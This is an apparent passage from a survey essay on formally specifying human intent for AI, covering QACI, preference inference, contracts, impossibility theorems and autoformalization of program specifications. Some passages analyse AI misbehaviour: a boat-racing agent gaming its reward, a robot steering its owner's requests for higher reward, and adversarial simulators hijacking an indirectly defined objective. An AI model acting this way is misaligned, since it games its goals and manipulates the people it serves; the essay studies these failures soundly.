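Leake and Persson believe that they have filled in most of the critical details. They write out the formulas for locating files and for the final score. They describe other parts, including the signature function, the evaluator that turns text into mathematics, and the AI itself, only by what those parts should do. For the laws of physics, they sketch a quantum computer that can simulate any universe a quantum algorithm can. To combine conflicting scores, they offer both a plain average and a bargaining rule that should make threats less effective, and they mark these definitions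 as tentative.

Threats matter because the deliberators' answer controls a powerful machine. *An argument against indirect normativity* doesn't disclose its argument, but it reports that Christiano agreed the argument was serious, and much of the discussion beneath it is about blackmail. One commenter replied that blackmail could subvert many kinds of AI, not only those with indirectly defined objectives. Another suggested that the deliberators would notice any problem that people can notice today. Noticing a problem helps only if they can still solve it from inside the process.

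### Is a file easier to find than a cup of coffee?

There is a good case that a file can be defined precisely. A file is a string of bits, and as with Jackson's keyboard, there is a definite answer to which bits a computer stores, so nobody has to judge borderline cases.

In principle, f could find the file anywhere. Suppose that q is a million random bits. A program could read a million pebbles on a beach, writing 1 for every dark pebble and 0 for every light one, and then flip the digits that differ from q. Putting in another file would mean swapping pebbles. This pair passes the test, but f has to contain a list of which digits to flip, which is about a million bits long. If a description of the owner's laptop and the right part of its memory takes 100,000 bits, the preference for short programs favours the laptop by a factor of about $2^{900{,}000}$. This defence works only because q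 is long and random. If the file were a million zeros, a short program that writes 0 for every pebble would find it on any beach. "Coffee" has no long, random string that a specification could contain to identify it.

The definition also still applies when the AI's model of the world changes, because it does not refer to cups or atoms. However, it has to work across all the candidate universes. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* concedes that the program for extracting data would return "garbage" in the vast majority of other worlds. The hope is that the cases where it works will outweigh the noise.

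One objection is that a program can predict the data without identifying the person who produced them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists ways in which a short program might predict what a person types. It could simulate part of the Earth, or the entire universe, and then read off what she types. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and copy their result. Simplicity here depends only on a program's length, not its running time. Simulating the universe is therefore probably "simpler" than simulating the Earth, because the universe's initial state is easier to describe.

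All of these programs reproduce the owner's record, but they may answer new questions differently. If the inhabitants of the other universe know that somebody will use their output to define an objective, they can copy the owner up to the last recorded answer and then substitute an answer that suits them. If their program is 10 bits shorter than the accurate one, it gets 1,024 times the weight, so it determines H(s). The vault's human simulator posed a similar problem.

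*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) raises related difficulties. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person may consist mostly of that description and so isolate nothing about her in particular. Such a specification also gives no obvious way to ask her a question that she never encounters in that universe. An agent with far greater resources might also control her surroundings, and so her answers, without her realising it. As partial defences, QACI penalises slow location programs and picks the matching state of the world closest in time, so that an attacker can't simply create copies of the file later.

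A file is probably easier to ground than coffee, but a person looks about as hard. It is unclear whether the owner would still be the same person after three hundred years of simulated reflection, just as it is unclear whether cold dregs are still coffee. One advantage of the indirect route is that a roughly accurate model of the owner might recognise and correct its own mistakes, provided it is accurate enough to be motivated to do so, whereas a mistake in a definition of coffee stays until somebody fixes it.

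### Inferring wants from behaviour

Christiano's 2012 proposal and QACI require only predicting what people would write, but extrapolated volition and formal metaethics require knowing what people value. The obvious evidence for that is what people do.

Suppose the owner picks coffee over tea every morning. An account of her behaviour combines a reward function R with a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into choices. At least three accounts fit:

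| The owner is … | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How she chooses | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rational | 1 | 0 | the highest reward | bring coffee |
| anti-rational | −1 | 0 | the lowest reward | bring tea |
| a creature of habit | 0 | 0 | always coffee | nothing makes any difference |

Watching her for longer does not show which account is right. If the coffee runs out and she takes tea over water, the rational account can give coffee 2, tea 1 and water 0. The anti-rational account can give them −2, −1 and 0 and predict exactly the same choices, because whatever maximises R minimises −R. The habit account also fits once "tea if there is no coffee" is added to its list. Every reward function fits her behaviour, since it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and does what she does. A robot that picks the wrong account may predict her perfectly and still do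 almost the worst possible thing for her.

Choosing the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, does not help here and may make matters worse. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of the owner's behaviour is a million bits long. The habit account needs that program and perhaps 100 extra bits to encode "ignore rewards". A rational account can be just as short if it gives her a reward of 1 for doing whatever the program does and 0 for anything else. Changing the sign of the reward turns this into an anti-rational account.

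A sensible account would include what she really wants and the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Anyone with this account can compute both her behaviour and how far each choice falls short of her best option, so the account must contain at least the information in both. The three short accounts contain hardly any information about mistakes, because in the rational and habit accounts she never makes any, and in the anti-rational account she always makes the worst one. If her real pattern of mistakes adds 5,000 bits, the preference for short programs favours the habit account over the sensible one by a factor of about $2^{4{,}900}$.

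The formal support is much stronger for the claim that the degenerate accounts are nearly as simple as possible than for the claim that the sensible account is more complex. The second claim depends on assumptions about people and about the programming language. The sensible account feels simple to us, perhaps only because human brains have an innate ability to interpret other humans.

An obvious reply is that nobody would take the anti-rational owner seriously. Two bits of information are enough to exclude the three degenerate accounts, and economists infer preferences from choices all the time. A common assumption is that people choose better options more often without always choosing the best:

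$$P(\text{coffee}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\text{coffee})}}{e^{\beta R(\text{coffee})} + e^{\beta R(\text{tea})}}$$

Here β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. If she takes coffee on 88 mornings out of 100, then β times the difference in reward is ln(88/12), or about 2. If β is positive, these choices imply that she prefers coffee. The difference in reward is about 2 if β is 1, and about 1 if β is 2, but this is only a change of unit.

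The assumption can be wrong in ways that matter more. Suppose she is sleepy in the morning, when β is 0.5, and alert in the evening, when it is 2. She chooses coffee over tea on 73 per cent of mornings, and reading over television on 73 per cent of evenings. A robot that assumes β is the same all day concludes that she cares equally about the two choices. But the difference between coffee and tea is worth four times as much to her as the difference between reading and television, so the robot might give up her coffee to protect her reading.

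It can also get the order wrong. Suppose she prefers tea, but on 80 per cent of mornings she is half asleep and takes whichever tin is at the front of the shelf, which is coffee nine times in ten. She then drinks coffee on 72 per cent of mornings, and observing more mornings only makes the robot more confident that she prefers coffee. If the robot suspected that the tins' positions affected her choice, it could place them at random. She would then drink coffee on only 40 per cent of mornings, which would reveal her preference for tea. Modest assumptions about rationality may therefore be enough if they include the mistakes a person makes. However, excluding every misleading account in advance comes close to writing down the correct one by hand.

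Examining the brain, as Ku proposes, would provide more evidence than behaviour alone. But a physical description of a brain doesn't include labels for wants, so somebody still has to decide which internal quantities count as valuing.

A further problem is that a robot that learns while it acts can influence the evidence. Suppose it asks its owner what she wants, then scores 1 for making coffee or 0.6 for making tea, because making tea often goes wrong. If she is equally likely to choose either, a neutral question gives an expected score of 0.8. If the robot first mentions that the tea is stale, she will certainly ask for coffee, and it scores 1. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when such incentives arise for certain kinds of agent and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids them entirely. In this example, a bonus of 0.4 whenever she asks for tea would mean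 the robot gained nothing by steering her. A machine that had to learn the preferences of all humanity could influence the evidence in more harmful ways, such as provoking people through their social media to see how they react.

### A specification that leaves people out

Experience with formal verification suggests a more radical response. Engineers who prove software correct try to keep the *trusted base* small. The trusted base is everything where a mistake could lead them to accept a system that doesn't do what they intended, and it always includes the top-level specification. Long specifications are dangerous because their parts interact. Ten separate concerns form 45 pairs that may need attention in the proof, and a hundred form 4,950. From this point of view, human beings are the worst thing to put in a specification, because they resemble an old, complicated program that nobody designed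 to be readable.

Engineers can sometimes remove a complicated part of a specification by proving something about a larger system. A proof about a C program normally depends on a formal account of C, and a mistake in that account could make the proof worthless. If the engineers also verify the compiler and the processor, they can state their theorem about what the finished device does. The account of C is then an internal detail of the proof, so a mistake in it either makes the proof fail or has no effect on what the device does. An AI's specification might similarly leave people out. The AI could still model them in detail wherever this served its top-level goal, and a proof would show that the models did serve it.

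This would avoid having to identify a person or infer what she values. It would also avoid having to justify why the specification refers to individual humans rather than, say, cells, societies or other animals.

But C can disappear from the theorem without loss because nobody who buys the device cares about C for its own sake. People do care about other people for their own sake, which weakens the comparison. The proof won't rule out mistakes in the AI's model of humans that don't affect the top-level goal, and if that goal never mentions humans, these could include mistakes that kill them. The designer would have to find a goal that can only be met if people fare well, and then show that it has this property.

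In Jackson's terms, a top-level specification that doesn't mention people is acceptable as a machine specification S, since the lift's S doesn't mention passengers either. But somebody would still have to write a requirement R that mentions people, or rely on an informal argument that they will be all right.

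## Is there a complete intent for a specification to capture?

The coffee robot's owner may have no wish about some of the outcomes the robot could bring about. The attempts so far, from lists of atoms to models of a person's reflection, look for a formula that matches what she wants, and they mostly assume that she has a definite wish about every outcome. Where she has none, a formula's verdict cannot be right or wrong about her intent, so somebody has to decide how the formula should treat that outcome.

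### What the refrigerator contract leaves out

Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator from an outside supplier. The contract should be precise enough that the buyer will be happy with anything that satisfies it. A first draft requires an internal temperature of 3 to 6 °C, a power consumption of at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below 100 dollars and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag could meet these conditions, and so could a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or fires projectiles across the kitchen when somebody opens the door.

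The same contract is also too strict. If a customer puts a working toaster inside the refrigerator or unplugs it, the temperature will rise above 6 °C, but nobody would blame the supplier. The contract would therefore also have to describe proper use, and that description would have gaps too. Smith concludes that it is generally impossible to include everything one wants and that people always write contracts against a background of common sense.

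He supports this with examples, not a proof, but anyone can think of more. What the examples imply about the buyer's intent is less clear. If asked whether the refrigerator may fire projectiles, she will immediately say no, though she has never considered the question. Her intent already covered that case, but the contract didn't. If the supplier asks whether the refrigerator must stay below 6 °C even when the kitchen reaches 45 °C, however, she may have no answer. A stronger compressor would cost more and make more noise, and she has never had to decide what that protection is worth to her.

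The AI researcher John McCarthy studied unstated conditions in a different setting, the prediction of what actions will achieve, and called the difficulty the qualification problem. One of his examples, from 1980, is using a boat to cross a river. This fails if the oars are missing or broken, if they don't fit the rowlocks, or if the boat leaks, and a rule that listed every such exception would be impossibly long. McCarthy's remedy was to write one catch-all exception:

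$$\text{Boat}(b) \wedge \neg \text{Ab}(b) \rightarrow \text{CanCross}(b)$$

Ab(b) means that something abnormal about b prevents the crossing. McCarthy combined such rules with circumscription, a form of reasoning that assumes as few abnormal things as the known facts allow. If nobody has mentioned a leak, the reasoner concludes that the boat can make the crossing, and it withdraws this conclusion if it learns of a leak.

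This works better for prediction than for specification. Most boats have no hidden holes, so it is usually right to assume that a boat is normal. But if we applied the same assumption to the contract, we would accept any refrigerator whose faults nobody had listed. A supplier looking for the cheapest product that passes might well end up with such a fault, and so might a machine looking for the easiest way to satisfy a coffee objective.

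### Vehicles in the park

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that no definition of an ordinary empirical term can provide for every case. Suppose a substance looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it, but emits a new kind of radiation. Past use of the word "gold" doesn't determine whether the word applies to this substance. Waismann called this "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already hesitate over some shades, whereas they would start to hesitate over "gold" if such a substance turned up. The diamond maximiser's programmers were in a similar position with carbon-14 before anyone had discovered neutrons.

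The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied this idea to law. In 1958 he gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he explained that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so their aim is partly indeterminate. The lawmakers had decided that peace in the park was worth giving up cars for, but they had not weighed that peace against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Somebody has to do so when a child arrives with one.

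Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to the 1958 version that words don't settle even the apparently clear cases. A truck is certainly a vehicle, but if veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, it is hard to say whether the rule forbids it. Fuller thought we have to ask what the rule is for. That probably resolves the case of the truck, which makes no noise and endangers nobody while it is on a pedestal. It helps less with the toy car, because the rule's purpose doesn't determine how much peace to give up for a child's fun.

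An instruction like "Bring me a strong, hot coffee" can leave the robot uncertain for four different reasons:

| Reason | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Strong" could refer to the taste or to the caffeine. | The owner knows which she meant and can say so. |
| Vagueness | At 50 °C, coffee is neither clearly hot nor clearly not hot. | Anyone can pick a limit in the borderline range. |
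| Unstated assumption | The robot must not take the cup from a stranger's table. | The owner agrees as soon as somebody mentions it. |
| No view yet | The café now sells a drink that tastes like coffee but contains no coffee beans. | The owner has to make up her mind. |

Smith's plastic bag violates an unstated assumption, whereas Hart's toy car is a case on which the rule's author had no view. To allow for cases like Hart's, one can represent the owner's intent as a function that returns "yes" or "no" for some outcomes and is undefined for others. A formal test that returns "yes" or "no" for every outcome must then add decisions she never made. If ten outcomes are open, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such tests agree with her wherever she has a view, and none is more faithful to her intent than the others. She would probably accept any sensible temperature limit, but she may later care a great deal which of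 the 1,024 tests the robot received.

She may not have an answer until she is asked. She might refuse the new drink if she first hears of it as a cheap imitation, but accept it if she first tastes it without knowing what it is. In both cases, she would sincerely report what she wants.

People can also be truly indifferent, for instance about the colour of the cup. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, a paper on natural and formal languages, distinguish indifference from "latent preferences", which people discover only through interaction and feedback. They cite an analysis of prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which found that users wrote longer ones as they kept trying. Some of the added words probably stated what users had assumed from the start, and others may have expressed preferences formed while looking at the pictures. Prompt length can't show how much each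 contributed.

### Why PDF resists specification

Intent leaves more cases open when several people have a say. Smith describes a chain that begins with citizens who want peace and a president who takes this to require a strong defence, and ends with a technician whose program has to distinguish a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. He asks whose intent counts if a correct program is one that does what people intended.

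Mike Dodds works at Galois, a research company that proves properties of software for its clients. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), he reports that when he asks clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they tend to say they haven't thought about that situation. When Galois finds that a system contradicts its documentation, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. This is one practitioner's experience, but he works for a company that sells verification, so he has little reason to exaggerate how rarely verification applies.

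Dodds lists five features that the most useful formal specifications often have. They use fairly simple mathematics and are easy to reason with. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it. The system's designers and users agree that the system should match the specification. The specification also doesn't change much when the system does.

Compilers and microkernels fit this description well. A compiler turns a program into machine code, and its specification can require the machine code to behave as the original program prescribes. The program and the machine code are both formal objects, so there is little room for disagreement about what they are. A microkernel, the small core of an operating system, accepts a fixed set of requests from other programs, and its specification can define the effect of each. Researchers have proved that the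 C compiler CompCert and the microkernel seL4 meet specifications of this kind. Dodds thinks doing the same for GCC, a much larger compiler, would be absurdly expensive but possible. Nobody could begin to verify the Chrome browser this way, because nobody has formally stated what a web browser is.

Programs that read PDF documents handle faulty files in slightly different ways, even though the format looks easy to specify, with a standard maintained by the PDF Association, countless documents and many programs that read them. If a document doesn't open, its recipient is likely to blame the reading program and not the program that produced the document, so reading programs try to repair mistakes. For example, if a document's index places the start of page 3 ten characters too early, one program might search for the page and display it, while another shows a blank. Either result could be defended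 as a reasonable attempt to handle a faulty document.

Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF for a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, and built a new language for it. In a large collection of documents, some clearly followed the standard and some were clearly malicious, but most were neither, and the researchers couldn't say whether those were good or bad. Dodds reports that the finished specification describes neither what existing PDF readers do nor what the researchers think they should do, and he sees no clear way to a version that people would accept.

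The article's title overstates this result. Galois did write a formal specification, and anyone could write another by declaring that a reader must reject every document with a mistake, but there is no agreement on which specification is right. One person ordering coffee doesn't have to reconcile the interests of many software companies, so PDF is weaker evidence about her than about the public rules and shared systems that Hart and Smith had in mind. Dodds's clients are a closer comparison because they had commissioned the systems themselves, and they still had no view on many of the situations he asked about.

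### How incomplete contracts work

Economists and lawyers have long studied agreements that don't cover every case. Their ideal is the complete contingent contract, which fixes an enforceable reward for every action in every possible state of the world. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out that writing one is routinely impossible, and suggest that the same is true of reward functions. Their example is a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. It doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or the buyer's right to refuse rotten peas.

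Some gaps in a contract arise because nobody thought of a case, or because a court could not verify what happened. The parties leave other gaps deliberately. Suppose a hurricane destroys the crop once in 500 deliveries, and a clause covering hurricanes would prevent a dispute costing 2,000 dollars. The clause would save 4 dollars on average, so if it costs 50 dollars to negotiate, it makes sense to leave it out. The parties may also plan to renegotiate later, when they expect to know more, or leave a judge to fill the gap. In such cases, an incomplete contract can be better than a complete one, even if the parties could write both.

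Contracts still work because law and custom supply much of their content as implied terms. For example, American sales law generally requires a merchant's goods to be fit for their ordinary purpose, so the buyer need not pay for rotten peas. "Ordinary purpose" has as much open texture as "vehicle", but a court doesn't need a definition that covers every future delivery, because it decides only the cases brought before it, and it already knows what happened in them.

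People expect each other to interpret instructions. Smith gives the example of soldiers, who can face a court martial for obeying an order to murder civilians. The designer of a reward function can't rely on such interpretation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and the system circled a few targets to collect points without finishing the race. A person with the same instruction would have known that they were supposed to race.

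Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps in their instructions from law and culture, as people do. This seems the right lesson to draw from contracts, although it replaces formal specification with something more like interpretation. The comparison also has limits. A court usually rules after the event, which is acceptable in a sale of peas because the seller can pay damages, but no ruling can undo an irreversible act. An AI system starts with the goal its designers give it and has no interests of its own to protect, but it can still come into conflict with them if that goal differs from what people want.

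### What do the impossibility arguments prove?

Some recent papers argue that complete specification is impossible even in principle. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, considers a specification that classifies situations as harmful or harmless. Let O be the true classification and I the information in the specification. The central theorem is

$$I(O;I) < H(O).$$

H(O) is the entropy of the true classification, and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that entropy the specification removes. So the theorem implies that some uncertainty about harm always remains.

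The first step of the proof assumes what the theorem is supposed to establish. It holds that O must contain information that I lacks, because O is "external" to the specification. The second step then derives a contradiction, since I would determine O completely if the specification captured harm perfectly. Suppose, however, that a health authority bans ten substances, and half of all deliveries to a kitchen contain at least one of them. Whether the next delivery breaks the ban is then uncertain by exactly one bit. A robot that has the list and can test for the substances removes all of that uncertainty, even though the authority wrote the list without any reference to the robot. Ruling out a perfect specification of harm would require a separate reason why harm is not like the list.

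Young suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree about which cases are harmful. But the theorem assumes that every case has a true classification, and there may be none for a case on which people remain evenly split after learning all the facts. Disagreement is better evidence for Hart's view that some questions are still open than for a hidden answer that no specification can capture. Young acknowledges that one could challenge the proof's assumptions, and presents several further claims only as conjectures.

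Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a more cautious claim. It concerns "static" specifications, which stop changing in response to the process they govern, and holds that they are not enough to keep an increasingly capable and autonomous AI aligned in new situations. The argument has three premises:

- Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose.
- Some human values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure.
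- An AI's own activity will change the world until any fixed statement of values no longer fits it.

Spizzirri argues that the known remedy for each of these problems runs into another of them. For example, a designer can respect the plurality of values by giving the machine several objectives without specifying how to trade them off. But the machine still has to weight the objectives to choose one action, and data about people's choices can't justify those weights.

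The third premise extends Waismann's argument, because the machine itself produces the unforeseen cases. Suppose a designer tells an assistant to get users' consent before it does anything important, and at the time "consent" means explicit approval. The assistant then becomes so familiar to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Whether this is still consent is a new question that the assistant's own behavior has raised.

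The paper says that it does not argue against specification in general or prove that no static solution exists. It accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor. The coffee robot is such a tool, and the first premise hardly affects it, because it is a fact about the owner that she wants coffee. The argument has more force against attempts to give an autonomous system a complete and permanent statement of human values.

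Wagner and colleagues prove a theorem about length. They compare describing a desired output, such as a picture, in ordinary language with producing it directly in a formal language. The specificity σ of a task is roughly the number of bits that an acceptable result must share with the one the user has in mind. An ordinary-language description then needs at least σ + Δ bits, where Δ is the overhead of using a general language for a special subject. The formal version needs H(Y) + R bits whatever the task, where H(Y) is the average number of bits required to single out one exact output and R is the formal language's redundancy. It follows that ordinary language cannot be shorter once σ reaches the threshold

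$$\sigma^* = H(Y) + R - \Delta.$$

With invented values of 1,000 bits for H(Y), 100 for R and 300 for Δ, the threshold is a specificity of 800 bits. A loose request with a specificity of 200 might take as few as 500 bits in English, compared with 1,100 in the formal language. A precise request with a specificity of 900 takes at least 1,200 bits in English, so the formal language is shorter at 1,100. A text would need about 300,000 characters, the length of a novel, to pick out any one image of 250 by 250 pixels from all possible ones.

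This is a good argument against giving up programming languages, but it has little bearing on whether intent can be formalised. The "formal language" in the theorem is the finished output, such as the pixels of the picture, and it always fixes every detail. Specification languages can leave details open, as Smith's formula A × B = C does. The theorem assumes that the user already has one exact output in mind. Wagner and colleagues add that latent preferences would make ordinary language less efficient, because people would have to keep revising their requests. But the theorem doesn't model people who are still forming their intent.

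Other papers rely on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. One such property is printing the word *coffee*. Given any program P, one can write a new program that runs P silently and then prints *coffee*. The new program has the property exactly if P eventually stops. An algorithm that could always detect the property could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

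"Prints the word *coffee*" is a well-defined property of programs. Rice's theorem is about *deciding* which programs have a property, so it applies only once someone has defined the property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) assumes that the objective is already specified and proves that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy it. It also argues that AI systems can still be built with guarantees from the start. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) likewise warns against reading the theorem as a claim about every particular case. CompCert's developers, for example, only had to prove one program correct, and they wrote it with the proof in mind.

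*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to conclude that evaluating alignment is undecidable for sufficiently general systems. It then uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a system may be safe even if its safety can't be proved within a given formal framework. Both results are also limits on checking alignment. The paper also notes that first-order theories with infinite models always have unintended ones, which is more relevant to specification and is a familiar difficulty from Putnam's argument.

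### Specifications that leave something open

None of these arguments rules out a specification that covers only part of what a person wants. Dodds gives the example of the borrow checker for the programming language Rust, which enforces only that a program will not cause memory errors. A program that passes may be useless or badly designed, but its users still benefit from the guarantee. For the coffee robot, a similar specification might be "the gripper never presses with more than 20 newtons". Engineers would need to designate and measure force, but they wouldn't have to define coffee or find out what the owner thinks of drinks without beans.

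Specification writers can also leave cases open on purpose. Computer Things, a newsletter about software, describes design specifications that keep a system's essential behaviour and omit implementation details. Even the successful specifications leave some cases open. The standard for the C programming language leaves the result of some operations undefined, and CompCert's theorem does not cover programs that perform them.

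A specification formally permits whatever it doesn't exclude, so what happens in the cases it leaves open depends on the machine. An ordinary program does only what its programmer wrote, so these gaps are usually harmless. They are more dangerous with an agent that maximises an objective, because it will sacrifice anything the objective omits for even a small gain. A partial specification is therefore safer as a limit on a machine that gets its purpose from elsewhere than as the entire objective of an agent that maximises it.

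A third possibility is to let the specification answer "ask" as well as "yes" and "no". Suppose an interruption costs the owner c, a mistake costs her L, and the robot's best guess is wrong with probability p. Asking is then worthwhile if

$$pL > c.$$

If an interruption costs 1 and the wrong drink costs 5, the robot should ask whenever its guess is more than 20 per cent likely to be wrong. If the mistake would ruin a laptop worth 2,000, it should ask even if the chance of a mistake is only 0.1 per cent. Asking also gives the owner a chance to form a view, so nobody has to decide about the beanless drink before the café starts selling it.

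But the robot has to recognise that it is in an open case, and a case that nobody foresaw may look like an ordinary one. The warning system at Thule, for example, reported the moon's echo as missiles. According to Smith, officials prevented a disaster by immediately conferring about the alarm. They considered a massive attack unlikely because the system was new, international tensions were fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. If a machine must consult people before any sufficiently drastic action, it doesn't have to notice that a situation is strange. But somebody has to specify which actions are drastic, and the people consulted need enough time and information to disagree with the machine.

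## How accurately can natural language now be translated into formal specifications?

Automatic translation of natural language into a formal language, known as autoformalization, is most likely to work for software, because a program's inputs and outputs are already formal objects that a specification can refer to directly. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) reserves "autoformalization" for source texts that already state everything. He uses "intent formalization" for the more common case where a request leaves things out, as most requests to AI coding assistants do.

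### Removing duplicates

Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. She may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. The example comes from HumanEval, a collection of small Python programming tasks, where the official answer is [1, 3, 4]. According to Lahiri, a typical language model instead writes a program that keeps one copy of each number.

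A postcondition is a formal condition that relates a program's output to its input and must hold whenever the program finishes. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had GPT-4 write postconditions for this task, and it produced one for each reading. For the official reading, it required every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input. This rules out [1, 2, 3, 4], because 2 occurs twice in the input, so it separates the two readings. But an empty list also satisfies it. Lahiri gives a stronger condition, which for input x and output y amounts to

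$$v \in y \iff \text{count}(v, x) = 1 \quad \text{for every number } v.$$

The output must now contain all the numbers that occur once in the input, and no others. This condition still allows [1, 1, 3, 4], which repeats the 1 even though the input contains it only once.

| Output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Intended? | GPT-4's condition | Lahiri's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 4] | yes | accepts | accepts |
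| [1, 2, 3, 4] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | no | accepts | accepts |

Researchers score specifications in much the same way as this table does. They check whether a specification is too strict by testing that it accepts the outputs of a program known to be correct. They check whether it is too loose by running faulty variants of the program, called mutants, and counting how many the specification rejects. Both tests are necessary because a condition that is always true passes the first and a condition that is always false passes the second. Neither condition in the table is too strict, but Lahiri's rejects two of the three wrong outputs and the other rejects one. Lahiri's condition would have a perfect score without the last row, so the score also depends on which mistakes the experimenters thought to include.

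Authors differ on which of these two properties they call soundness. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, call a specification sound if everything it admits is intended, whereas Lahiri calls it sound if it admits everything intended.

| Property | Lahiri's word | Word in Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Not too strict | sound | complete |
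| Not too loose | complete | sound |

Expert readers also miss specifications that are too weak. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repetitions. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test that altered the expected outputs showed that an empty result always passes, because the specification did not require the common elements to appear. Across the evaluation, such tests exposed three wrong labels and two specifications with copying errors that the human reviewers had overlooked.

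### From postconditions to contracts

Endres and colleagues evaluated GPT-4 on a version of HumanEval with more tests. For up to 96 per cent of the problems, it could produce a postcondition that was not too strict. These postconditions rejected up to 81 per cent of faulty programs on average. To collect the faulty programs, the researchers had language models attempt the same problems and kept the attempts that failed at least one test. These should contain more natural mistakes than programs altered at random, for example by swapping a plus for a minus.

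The researchers then tested the method on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. A postcondition catches a bug if it distinguishes the faulty version of the code from the repaired one. The generated postconditions caught 64 bugs, or about one in eight according to Lahiri, including some that an established tool for inferring conditions from program runs had missed. One bug was in a function that reverses the direction of a line. The function kept only about ten digits of precision. GPT-4 wasn't shown the bug report, but its postcondition required the new direction to be exactly the negative of the old one, and the faulty function failed that condition. The model could rely on general knowledge of geometry here, since reversing a line has an agreed meaning.

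A postcondition can also raise false alarms if it ignores what the programmer assumed about the input. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns the largest prime factor of n, whose description says that n is greater than 1 and not prime. An earlier model-written postcondition required only that the result be a prime that divides n. This is too loose, because it accepts 2 as the answer for 12, when the correct answer is 3. It is also too strict, because a verifier that tries n = 1, which the description excludes, reports an error in a correct program.

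Richter and Wehrheim had models write contracts, which combine a postcondition with a precondition that states which inputs the program must handle. Contracts led to fewer false alarms than postconditions alone, and the models' preconditions generally matched the developers' intent. The larger problem was still that many contracts were too loose to rule out faulty programs. Dai and colleagues report from the same study that, of GPT-5's contracts that raised no false alarm on the correct program, only 39.5 per cent rejected every faulty variant.

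This figure is much lower than GPT-4's 81 per cent, but the two measure different things. If a specification has an independent 0.81 probability of rejecting each of five faulty programs, the probability that it rejects all five is 0.81⁵, or about 35 per cent. A specification must reject all of them to serve as a guarantee.

### Asking about examples

Most people find it easier to judge an example than a formula. The system TiCoder therefore generates several candidate programs, along with tests on which they disagree. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each test, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with her answers. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", the user might have to judge whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If she answers "no", TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements.

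In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder with Python developers, who had to judge whether AI-generated code was correct. Lahiri, who also worked on TiCoder, reports that the 15 professional developers judged correctly 84 per cent of the time with it and 40 per cent without it, and with less mental effort. The difference is large and statistically significant, but the sample is small and the tasks came from benchmarks. Another limitation is that the study measured whether developers could recognise correct code for a given task, which is easier than discovering that their own request was ambiguous.

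TiCoder asks the user about a case only if its candidate programs disagree on it. If they all keep one copy of each duplicated item, it won't ask whether the user wanted to drop every copy.

### Formalising the same request in two languages

When no user is available, a system can translate the request many times and take the most common result, but this fails if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Dai and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for the largest position at which a list's element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. They sampled 30 specifications from the model Qwen3.6-Flash. Five were correct, but eight made the same error of allowing −1 as an answer for every list, so taking the most common result would give the wrong specification.

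For example, in the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the only drop is from 6 to 0, so the answer is 1, counting positions from 0. A program that scans backwards and stops one step too early misses this drop and returns −1, and the specification that won the vote accepts that result.

Dai and colleagues try to make such repeated errors less likely by formalising each task in two specially built languages. They proceed as follows:

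1. A model writes ten specifications of the task in ordinary logical notation. Some of these are usually wrong.
2. A program cuts them into fragments and uses the fragments as the vocabulary of two new formal languages. Each language can express all ten specifications.
3. The model formalises the task ten times in each language.
4. A solver, which is a program that can prove or refute logical formulas, looks for a specification in one language that is equivalent to one in the other. If it finds such a pair, the method accepts the specification.

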